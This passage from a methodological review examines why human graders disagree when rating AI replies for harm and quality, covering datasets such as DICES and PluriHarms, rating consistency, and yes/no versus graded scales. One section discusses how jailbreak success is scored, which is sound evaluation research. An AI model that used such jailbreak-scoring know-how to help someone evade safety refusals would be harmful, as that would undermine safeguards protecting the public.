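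| Group in DICES-350 | Graders | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| All Asian graders | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
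| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect, but some combinations of gender and ethnicity did. After a correction for the number of tests, only the index for White men remained significant. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this result to White men choosing "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". That can't be the whole explanation, because alpha already accounts for how often a group uses each label.

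Agreement within groups matters more for this view than the index does. If most disagreement came from differences between these groups, agreement would be high within each one, but the highest figure in the table is only 0.238. Two White men disagree almost as much as a White man and someone outside that group. Asian women agree less with each other than with everyone else. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that such a group contains subgroups with different outlooks, which is hard to check with nine people.

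The second dataset, D3, contains ratings of offensive social media posts by more than 4,000 people in eight world regions. Several regions pass the corrected test, including North America (1.31) and sub-Saharan Africa (1.36). But alpha within the regions is only 0.09 to 0.14, so most of the disagreement is again between people from the same region.

### Strictness and the Rasch model

Groups can also differ in how strict they are, which the index does not measure directly. The many-facet Rasch model estimates strictness separately from the other influences on a score. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give it in this form:

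ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = B − D − C − F

B is the level of the thing graded, here how harmful a reply is. D is the difficulty of the criterion, C is the grader's reluctance to give higher scores, and F is the difficulty of that particular step from one score to the next. All four are measured on the same scale. The steps can differ in size, so moving from no credit to half credit may be easier than moving from half to full.

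If an average grader has a 50% chance of calling a reply harmful in a yes/no judgment, a grader who is one unit more reluctant has a 27% chance. When a reply is so harmful that the average grader flags it 95% of the time, the reluctant grader flags it 88% of the time. The same difference in strictness therefore produces much more disagreement on borderline replies than on clear ones.

A Rasch analysis of the 36,400 DICES-350 ratings, published in 2025, found that Asian graders marked 39.1% of conversations unsafe, White graders 28.7%, and all other graders 33.9%. It calls these "detection rates", but a higher rate shows better detection only if the extra conversations were unsafe. The difference between White and Asian graders was statistically significant (p = 0.025), while age and gender had no significant effect. The comparison includes only 25 White and 21 Asian graders, so the evidence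 is weaker than the 36,400 ratings suggest.

Asian graders were thus the strictest group on average but also one of the least cohesive, so their average does not represent a shared opinion. Some of them must be much stricter than others, or strict about different conversations.

The model also cannot show whether a difference in strictness is legitimate. Its basic form is built on the assumption that all graders would rank the replies in the same order of harm and differ only in how strict they are. Niu and colleagues recommend it for finding and correcting bias, but someone who thinks that Asian graders have good reasons for their judgments could accept every estimate and still reject the correction.

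The 2025 analysis also simulated teams drawn from the DICES graders. Mean reliability was 62.2% for teams of three, 65.8% for six, 69.0% for eight and 70.3% for ten. These percentages come from a procedure that combined pairwise agreement with majority votes, so they are not comparable with an alpha or an ICC. More diverse teams were more reliable (correlation 0.58), but larger teams also tended to be more diverse. Among teams of eight, the best mix of ethnic groups reached 70.1%, about one point above the average for that size. The simulation showed no sign that mixing ethnic groups reduced agreement, as it should have if the groups held opposing views of safety.

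### PluriHarms

DICES records a few demographic facts about each grader, which may be weak evidence of the grader's values. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured values too. In that study, 100 people in the United States rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. An example defined each end of the scale (asking about the weather in Seattle was a 0), and graders placed everything else according to their own values. The researchers chose prompts likely to divide people, and 64% of the prompts were near the middle of the intended range of harm. They also gave each grader questionnaires on moral beliefs, life-guiding values, empathy, openness and knowledge of AI.

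Li and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in the ratings different kinds of information could explain.

| Information in the model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm and the values at stake | 27.3% |
| Traits of the grader | 2.3% |
| Traits of the grader and combinations of those traits | 6.9% |

Graders gave higher ratings if they had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more. Men, more educated graders and more liberal graders gave lower ratings. Ethnicity, coded as White or not, had no significant effect by itself. In the DICES analysis, ethnicity mattered and gender did not, so the influence of both seems to vary across safety tasks.

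Even the 6.9% may overestimate how much traits explain. The model retains 24 predictors for only 100 people. In an ordinary regression, 24 predictors with no real connection to harm judgments would account for about a quarter of the differences between those people's average ratings by chance. The model also gives each prompt its own baseline but doesn't do the same for each grader, so its significance tests treat a person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effect of that person's traits.

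Knowing how a person had rated other prompts helped much more. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one grader's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict the same grader's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 with the average ratings of all graders and 26 with no ratings. Using a grader's own ratings improved predictions for every model they tested this way.

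This is good evidence that graders differ in consistent ways, but those differences need not come from their values. One person may simply use higher numbers than another for the same opinion. Gordon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a toxicity model predicts individual annotators' ratings far better once it shifts its scores up or down by a fixed amount for each annotator. When GPT-4.1 received a written summary of a grader's values instead of their ratings, its error was 23 points. Li and colleagues conclude that such summaries miss some of what drives judgments. A list of values would not show, for example, how a person uses the numbers.

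### What the small effects mean

Li and colleagues defend the 2.3% by saying that the design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation is between prompts. This defense has some merit, because a grader's traits stay the same across all 150 prompts and so by themselves can explain only differences between graders' average ratings. If those differences made up 10% of the variance, 2.3% would be almost a quarter of the most that traits could explain.

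But the limit does not apply to interactions between traits and prompts, such as religious graders objecting more to sexual content. Li and colleagues also tested these interactions and found "small yet significant" effects. The largest coefficient was 0.036 on standardised variables, or about 0.1% of the variance. It is also unclear whether most of the variation is between prompts, since their best linear model of the prompt text explained only 39.1%.

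A fairer test measures what share of the differences between graders their traits explain. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) did this for eight datasets, though not for PluriHarms, in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They first modelled each rating as a combination of the item, the individual grader and error. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance between graders by 5.25% on average, and by 7.41% in DICES-990. A grader's cultural zone, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe, reduced it by 5.08%. These traits leave most of the difference between graders unexplained, even after variation between items is accounted for.

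One explanation is that these categories miss the values that matter. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) supports this. Its models predicted annotators' labels better from an identifier linked to their past labels than from demographic attributes, and adding the attributes to the identifier gave no improvement. However, PluriHarms measured values directly and still explained little. It condensed 21 psychological measures into three broad factors, which it describes as weakly interpretable, and this may have lost some relevant detail. The other explanation is that most disagreement has little to do with groups. People may hold opinions that no category predicts, use the scale differently, or rate inconsistently. A later reanalysis of PluriHarms examined the last possibility.

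Small average effects can still matter for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided graders into four cultural quadrants by how traditional or secular their countries are and how much those countries value self-expression over survival. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items probably had an "unsafe" majority in exactly one quadrant, including 13.1% in DICES-990. A project with no graders from that quadrant would label those items safe.

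Some of that 10% is due to chance. With two groups of ten graders, an item qualifies if six people in one group and four in the other call it unsafe. If everyone were equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe", whatever their culture, more than a quarter of items would qualify. Under a stricter threshold, the overall rate falls to about 3%. But chance does not easily explain the pattern in DICES-990, where only the more traditional, survival-oriented quadrant rated 107 items unsafe, and only the other quadrant rated 23 unsafe. Group differences there are real, but they account for a small part of the disagreement.

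### How to keep disagreement in the results

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to publish how many graders gave each score. Readers can then see whether most graders would accept the mean or whether they were split. Researchers can also train models, including reward models, to predict the distribution of scores instead of the mean. But Gordon and colleagues point out that a distribution shows how many people disagree, not who they are or why they disagree.

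Group-level scores give part of that information. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports them for AI-generated images. Graders scored the images from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe), once for themselves and once for other people.

| Mean harm score | Men | Women | White graders | Black graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to you | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Harmful to others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

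The gap between men and women shrinks from 0.23 to 0.09 when graders are asked about harm to other people rather than to themselves, and the gap between White and Black graders shrinks from 0.43 to 0.20. If graders are asked only whether an image "is harmful", they have to decide whose harm to judge, and that alone could produce disagreement. However, in *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image safety, individual graders were more consistent about harm to themselves than about harm to others.

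A group's higher mean can reflect stronger objections or a different use of the scale. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) proposes measures of how demographic groups use such scales. Group scores can also make members of a group seem to agree more than they do, as with the Asian graders in DICES. Publishing the spread within each group next to its mean would reduce that risk.

Many systems still need one decision, such as whether to block a reply. Gordon and colleagues propose using a simulated jury to make it. The developer decides who should sit on the jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system fills the seats at random with matching annotators from a dataset, and a model trained on each annotator's labels predicts the scores they would give. The system repeats the draw many times and reports the median of the juries' average scores.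 It can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the decision.

In a test, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's labels implied, which changed 14% of the decisions about toxicity. The model, which had past labels from the people it imitated, had an average error of 0.62 in predicting individual jurors, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same answer. Predicting a whole culture's verdict is harder. The language models Saakyan and colleagues tested did not reliably beat a rule that called every item unsafe.

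Someone still has to decide whose judgment counts on a jury, and a company could fill the seats with people likely to approve of its product. Unlike with a majority vote, outsiders can see the jury's composition and object to it. Both juries and group scores need far more ratings than most projects collect. With three graders per answer, a group may include only one grader or none.

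## The view that some ratings record no stable judgment

The error view and the view that graders differ in their values both assume that each grader had an opinion about the reply. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that researchers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine ratings. A grader who has never formed a view of a reply, but must give it a number, might rate it 3 for harm one day and 1 the next without misreading it or changing their values.

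If many ratings record no stable judgment, a majority vote does not recover a shared one, and a wide spread of scores is not evidence of diverse values. But Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another, and weaker preferences when the question is abstract or about values, as questions about harm often are.

### Opinions that people form when asked

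The argument comes from research on surveys. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was so low that many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers can change a lot when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

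The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often construct a preference when asked for it, using whichever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score when rating each on a scale. They also respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. A constructed preference still contains some information, because the considerations behind it are real, but different wording might have produced a different score.

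Someone with firm views may answer a vague question differently each time because they interpret it differently, so unstable answers alone do not show that a person has no opinion.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each. They illustrate the kinds with *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,396 people talked to language models, often about controversial subjects, and scored the replies without guidelines on what makes a reply good. In 44 cases, the same person gave the same reply from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points.

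| Kind of response | What produces the rating | Example of one person's scores | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | the grader has no view but must answer | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 25 | exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | whichever considerations come to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 | improve the question and interpret with caution |
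| Measurement artifact | confusion, inattention or a faulty task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 | fix the task or screen graders |
| Genuine preference | a real view, perhaps not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 | use it for training |

These counts do not show how common each kind is among ratings in general, because the sample contains only inconsistent ones. The researchers also could not observe what the graders were thinking. They classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks in that class. But a grader might give a greeting 50 one time because it is unremarkable and 100 another time because nothing is wrong with it, which would be uncertainty about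 the scale rather than a non-attitude.

The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions, and none concerned the value-laden or subjective content where the paper expects the problem to matter most. Inconsistent ratings of that content were mostly constructed preferences, so the PRISM cases support Slovic's account of value judgments better than Converse's.

### Similar prompts with different scores

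The paper's broader counts of inconsistency include ratings that people had good reason to vary. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the grader may have scored the replies differently because one was better.

PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven prompt pairs and counted 240 of the 673 rating pairs (35.7%) as inconsistent. But four of the seven prompt pairs differed in a way that should affect harm, such as how graphic a description the user wanted. By the paper's own detailed classification, about 106 of the 240 rating pairs counted as inconsistent gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected.

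The remaining three pairs are a better test because the prompts in each pair make essentially the same request in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One grader gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The rewording may have made a real difference to the request, since the first version scored 15 points higher on average, but that can hardly explain a gap of 100. This is reasonable evidence that some harm ratings are unstable, though it comes from only three pairs, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

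### The inconsistency ratio

To measure the consistency of each grader, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. They kept only the labels on which all three models agreed, and only themes in which a grader had rated at least five prompts. They then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the grader's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from that grader's scores

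They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable views, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Dividing by the grader's own baseline accounts for some people using more of the scale than others.

This view does not account for differences between the prompts. In PluriHarms, prompts on the same theme differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had a model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and then selected from these. In one example, the versions run from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a request for a guide to smuggling guns.

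Suppose a grader scores five prompts about guns 15, 30, 50, 70 and 85, in order of harm. The variance of these scores is about 813. If the grader's scores for all 150 prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, random sets have an average variance of about 833, so the ratio is 0.98. By this measure, the grader seems to have no real view of guns. A grader who gives all five prompts 80 merely because they mention guns has a ratio of 0 and seems to have a very stable view.

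This problem may also explain the paper's correlation of −0.65 between a grader's inconsistency and their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness. But a grader who rates every prompt about a sensitive theme as harmful will tend to have a high average and a low ratio, while one who separates the innocent questions from the dangerous ones will tend to have a lower average and a higher ratio. The correlation could therefore arise even if both graders would give the same scores the next day.

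The paper's statistical model of the ratio suggests the same thing. Of the variance that the model assigns to themes, graders and leftover error, about 51% comes from differences between themes and only about 11% from differences between graders. This would happen if the ratio partly measured how varied the prompts in each theme are, although it could also happen if people had less settled views on some themes than on others.

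### The effect of removing inconsistent graders

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent graders flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Their appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the graders, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

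To label each item, the researchers repeatedly drew five graders and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Filtering to the more consistent half of the graders changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) compared with drawing from all of them. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

Even that is a substantial change, but it does not show that the new labels are better. Like the filters in HelpSteer2, this filter changes whose judgments count. If the ratio penalises people who distinguish between prompts, the filter removes some of the most careful graders. Subtracting each prompt's average score before calculating the variance would partly correct this.

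Ghafouri and colleagues do respond to several other objections. One is that inattention explains the inconsistency. They reply that the inconsistency persists among graders who pass attention checks and that it varies with wording and content. Another is that a better statistical model of noise could handle all of the inconsistency. They answer that such a model would not distinguish a rating with no information about values from one that is informative only under a particular wording, and that these need different remedies. They leave open whether filtering or weighting graders by consistency would improve a reward model.

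GPT-4.1 successfully predicted people's PluriHarms ratings from their other ratings, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view, that most harm ratings are close to random.

### People who grade the same thing twice

Repeated grading is more direct evidence because the item stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of the 75 (68%).

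Participants repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. When they had first called a reply "much better", they preferred it again in 73.9% of 46 comparisons, compared with 58.6% of 29 comparisons for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could easily be due to chance. Across both groups, 32% of preferences changed, but not all of these were reversals, because a preference that became a tie also counted as a change.

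In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The four tasks included detecting offensive language. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's labels 66.7% of the time. Individual workers' self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless workers cannot explain the result.

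Experts can also be inconsistent. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five researchers score an AI assistant's answers on four criteria, mostly with labels worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of the 35 questions were duplicates, and the experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases (weighted kappa 0.69). Since the duplicates were in the same set, some experts may have remembered their earlier scores, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

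Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page secretly showed the reply they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply. This supports Slovic's claim that people assemble reasons on the spot, and it is sometimes taken as evidence that graders barely have preferences. But the page did not show the replies side by side, so participants may have forgotten the text, and some explanations still fitted the original choice. The 91% measures how often people missed a swap, not how often they would choose differently if asked again.

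### A ceiling on agreement between people

If two graders hold identical opinions but each sometimes answers inconsistently, they will match each other only about as often as each matches their own earlier answers. So intra-rater reliability roughly limits how much agreement between graders researchers can expect, however good the rubric and however similar the graders' values.

Abercrombie and colleagues found that people labeling offensive language contradicted themselves on 25.6% of texts and each other on 31.7%. Most of the disagreement between people could therefore have occurred even if they all held the same views. The 6.1-point gap somewhat understates real differences, because unstable answers sometimes make people with opposite views agree. If each label departs from the grader's settled view 15% of the time, independently and at the same rate for every text, the two figures imply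 that a typical pair of graders held opposite views on about one text in eight.

The 31.7% alone could be explained entirely by careless work or entirely by different values. DICES-350 and PluriHarms have much the same limitation, because each person rated each item only once. Single ratings are normal. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

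The ceiling applies to graded scores too. In the drug-discovery study, weighted kappa was 0.59 between experts, fairly close to the 0.69 for experts repeating their own work. The comparison is rough because the 0.69 comes from only five questions.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two kinds of agreement could also reveal why graders disagree. They proposed that graders who are consistent with themselves but not with each other have different perspectives, while low agreement of both kinds suggests ambiguous items, a difficult task or poor work. To test this, two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across tasks), and their final labels did not predict either kind of agreement. Repeated grading can show how much disagreement is unstable, but there is little evidence that it can identify the cause.

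A grader can also give stable scores while measuring the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both could pass every consistency check. Something similar seems to have happened when Granqvist and colleagues asked experts whether the assistant had stayed within its intended role and used its abilities properly. One expert marked 1 of 30 answers as falling short and another marked 13, which the researchers attribute to how the experts interpreted the rubric.

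## The view that graded scales are the problem

Graders may disagree because of the form of the question, as well as because of careless mistakes, different values or unsettled opinions. On this view, people can reliably say whether a reply contains a particular thing, but not how much credit it deserves. Researchers who ask for a score from 1 to 5 therefore create much of the disagreement they measure, and they should ask a set of yes/no questions instead.

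### Presence and amount

Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn, and a model's reply gives sound first aid but never says when to see a doctor. Any careful grader can see that this advice is missing, but each grader has to decide how serious the omission is, weigh it against what the reply got right and choose between a 2, a 3 and a 4. Two graders can notice the same things and still give different scores. With a yes/no criterion, they only report whether the advice is there. The author of the rubric decides once how many points to deduct for the omission, and that decision applies to every score.

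Some of the evidence on harm ratings fits this argument. In the red-teaming study by Ganguli and colleagues, binarising the scores raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.32 to 0.49, and in the worked kappa table the graders agreed least about half credit. Agreement can also be high when graders use yes/no criteria from the start. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers each made 200 yes/no judgments about whether answers met a criterion. They agreed on 94.5% of the judgments, with a kappa of 0.82. Their agreement with an AI judge was lower, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.69.

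On longer scales, graders often give scores that are close but not identical. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators used 1-to-5 scales to rate an AI system's summaries of legal reasoning. Depending on the quality they were rating, they gave the same score in 64% to 100% of cases and were within one point of each other in at least 89%. This suggests that graders share a sense of better and worse but put the boundaries between grades in different places. But close scores are also common by chance, since two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would be within one point 52% of the time, and more often if most scores were high, as they were here.

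Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, found a similar pattern for an AI judge. It matched the reference labels on 87% of answers for factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, but on only 38% to 58% for four graded criteria such as helpfulness. On the graded criteria, it was within one step of the reference label 85% to 93% of the time. A language model generated the reference labels, so these figures provide little evidence about human graders. The difference could also be due to what the criteria measure, since only one was yes/no. They do not conclude that either format is better, and recommend yes/no criteria where a threshold is defensible and graded criteria where the gradations are meaningful.

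### What a yes/no verdict leaves out

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) make the main argument for graded scales in safety evaluation in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Most earlier studies scored each attempt as a success or a failure, and many counted any reply that did not refuse as a success, even though a model can agree to help and then produce nonsense. One paper reported a 43% success rate for a method used against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they found that the replies were mostly empty or incoherent.

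They hired five graders and told them to judge each reply by how much it would help someone with the harmful goal. A 1 meant the reply was useless, and a 5 meant it gave all the help a competent model could give. The guidelines ran to over six pages with examples and included rules for partial credit. A reply earned some credit if the user had asked for a finished email and the model only explained how to write one. Ethical alternatives and general harmless information earned no credit. Factual errors lowered the score depending on how serious they were and how much correct content remained. Warnings lowered the score only if they appeared inside the text the user had asked for and made it less convincing.

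These rules explain when a reply deserves partial credit but give little guidance on how much. Grades 2, 3 and 4 share one description, "partial help of varying quality", so graders must choose among them without written boundaries. Someone who thinks scales are the problem would expect graders to disagree here. Souly and colleagues labeled each of 1,361 replies with the median of five graders' scores, which they say reduces noise. Their account of the grading gives no figure for agreement among the graders, so it does not show how much noise there was.

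Most of the replies were probably easy to grade. The StrongREJECT evaluator, an AI judge, had an average error of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average error was 0.039 on replies whose median human grade was the lowest possible and 0.196 on the rest. These averages imply that about 24% of the replies had a median human grade above the lowest, and that the other three-quarters or so were labeled simply as useless.

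Souly and colleagues compared nine automated evaluators with the human medians. In the table, a positive number in the third column means the evaluator overstated harm on average.

| Evaluator | Output | Average bias | Average error on replies people scored above the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching for non-refusal | yes/no | +0.48 | 0.37 |
| AI judge asked whether the model refused | yes/no | +0.35 | 0.25 |
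| PICT | yes/no | +0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4 Judge | graded | +0.21 | 0.21 |
| PAIR | graded | +0.15 | 0.22 |
| HarmBench | yes/no | +0.01 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | graded | +0.01 | 0.20 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | graded | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| OpenAI moderation | yes/no | −0.16 | 0.76 |

String matching overstated harm the most, by almost half of the scale on average. It searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a success.

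This result shows that "did not refuse" is a poor definition of harm, but it doesn't show that yes/no scoring caused the bias. GPT-4 Judge and PAIR give graded scores and still overstated harm, while HarmBench gives only yes or no and had almost no bias. HarmBench checks for the harmful behaviour itself, so a better definition of harm seems to have mattered more than extra grades.

Graded scales have a clearer advantage in the last column. An evaluator that can only answer 0 or 1 must be off by 0.5 whenever people score a reply 0.5. Accordingly, the graded evaluators had some of the smallest errors on replies that gave at least some help. But their lead over HarmBench was small, and the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had no lead. All these comparisons are between automated scores and a human median, so they cannot show whether individual people agree about how much a partly useful reply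 helps.

### Two grades or three

The best-known evidence against partial credit comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks. For each criterion, a grader chooses "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", and "partially satisfied" earns half the points. Nine experts judged 303 reports, and the researchers compared the verdicts of three AI judges with these reference judgments.

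Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each grade. A grade's F1 score combines the proportion of the judge's uses of that grade that were right according to the experts and the proportion of the experts' uses of it that the judge found. Macro-F1 was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two grades and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

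The drop of about 20 points partly reflects the measure. A judge that guessed at random, using each grade as often as the experts did, would get a macro-F1 of about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa gives:

two grades: (0.76 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.52

three grades: (0.567 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.35

After allowing for chance, the gap between the best figures narrows from 0.19 to 0.17, so the AI judges still agreed less with the experts when the middle grade counted.

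But the comparison doesn't test what happens when graders answer yes/no questions. Sharma and colleagues produced the two-grade results by merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" after the grading. Merging two grades can never lower the share of exact matches, because it turns some disagreements into agreements and leaves the other scores' agreement unchanged. In the worked kappa table, merging two neighbouring grades also raised kappa, although no grader had changed a score. Graders who had to choose between yes and no from the start might have put their borderline cases on different sides.

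Macro-F1 also gives the middle grade a third of the weight, however rarely graders use it. If F1 averaged 0.70 for the two outer grades, for example, a macro-F1 of 0.567 would mean an F1 of only 0.30 for the middle one. The three systems' average scores were 0.06 to 0.08 higher with partial credit than without. Since the middle grade is worth half, criteria that the judges called partially satisfied must have accounted for about 12% to 16% of the available points, after subtracting partial penalties. Poor agreement on a fairly small share of the points could therefore produce much of the drop.

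The claim about discriminative power rests on how well the benchmark separates the systems. Their order was the same under both schemes.

| System | Score with partial credit | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 |

Partial credit didn't help to separate these three systems, since the gaps between them were slightly wider without it. The order was the same either way, so the extra ambiguity of partial credit didn't visibly distort the ranking. Three systems are too few to show whether partial credit would help to separate others, such as two models whose answers are usually incomplete to different degrees.

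All the agreement figures in this test compare experts with AI judges. They would be just as low if people agreed perfectly with each other about partial satisfaction and the AI judges misunderstood it.

### Middle grades that people agree on

Agreement between people on three-grade scales can be high. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests models on human rights. Two annotators labelled answers as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with those rights, and then each reviewed some of the other's work. They agreed on 81.9% of 270 answers, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.80. For the JailbreakQR dataset, described in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), three annotators labelled 400 replies to harmful requests as failed, partially successful or successful. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.823.

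These coefficients look almost the same as the kappa of 0.82 for the yes/no criteria in *BLUEX v2*, but they penalize near misses less. Exact agreement in *UDHRBench* was about 13 percentage points lower than in the exam study. The *UDHRBench* annotators had also written the questions, and the sample deliberately included many misaligned answers, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. Still, the results rule out the strong claim that people cannot use a middle grade consistently. Graders seem able to do so when the grade has a definite meaning and they know the task well.

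### Yes/no criteria with a scale inside them

Graders who use yes/no criteria instead of a scale still have to judge degree if a criterion contains a word such as "adequate" or "partially". Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, had an AI judge apply yes/no criteria to university chemistry answers that people had already graded. On one criterion, whether the student "partially explains" a relationship between two kinds of energy, the judge agreed with the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers. Kappa was −0.385, which is worse than chance.

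Rao and Callison-Burch report that the judge tended to give credit for partial explanations where the human grader had not. The rubric had a separate criterion for fully explaining the relationship, worth about 2 points, while a partial explanation was worth about 1. The criteria for that question add up to about 8.9 points, but no student scored above 7.9. Human graders therefore seem to have treated the two criteria as alternatives, giving a full explanation about 2 points rather than 3. The AI judge considered each criterion separately, and may have credited full explanations under both because a full explanation contains a partial one. If so, the judge and the graders may have agreed about the quality of many answers and disagreed only about what "partially" meant. A similar pair of criteria on another question had a kappa of 0.55 for the full explanation and 0.11 for the partial one.

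A three-level scale would have avoided this confusion, because a grader who chooses "full" cannot also choose "partial". The rubric in effect split such a scale into two yes/no questions, with no explanation of how they were related.

A criterion can be ambiguous even if it contains no word of degree. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the others unchanged, where one criterion is that no other sheet is modified. If an AI system restyles a header on another sheet, the verdict depends on whether the grader counts formatting as a modification. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe an AI judge's verdict on such a criterion as effectively a coin flip. Graders who disagreed here would be disagreeing about what "modified" means rather than about degree, so requiring a yes/no answer would not bring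 them closer together.

Dividing a judgment into parts can also lower agreement. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), nine people reviewed 40 replies. Reliability was 0.88 for whether a reply was unsafe, but only 0.54 for "legitimization" and 0.63 for "enablement", the two judgments behind that verdict. People who disagree about why a reply is unsafe can still agree that it is. A single verdict doesn't show their disagreement, but a rubric that adds up points for each reason would include it in the score.

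### The length of the scale

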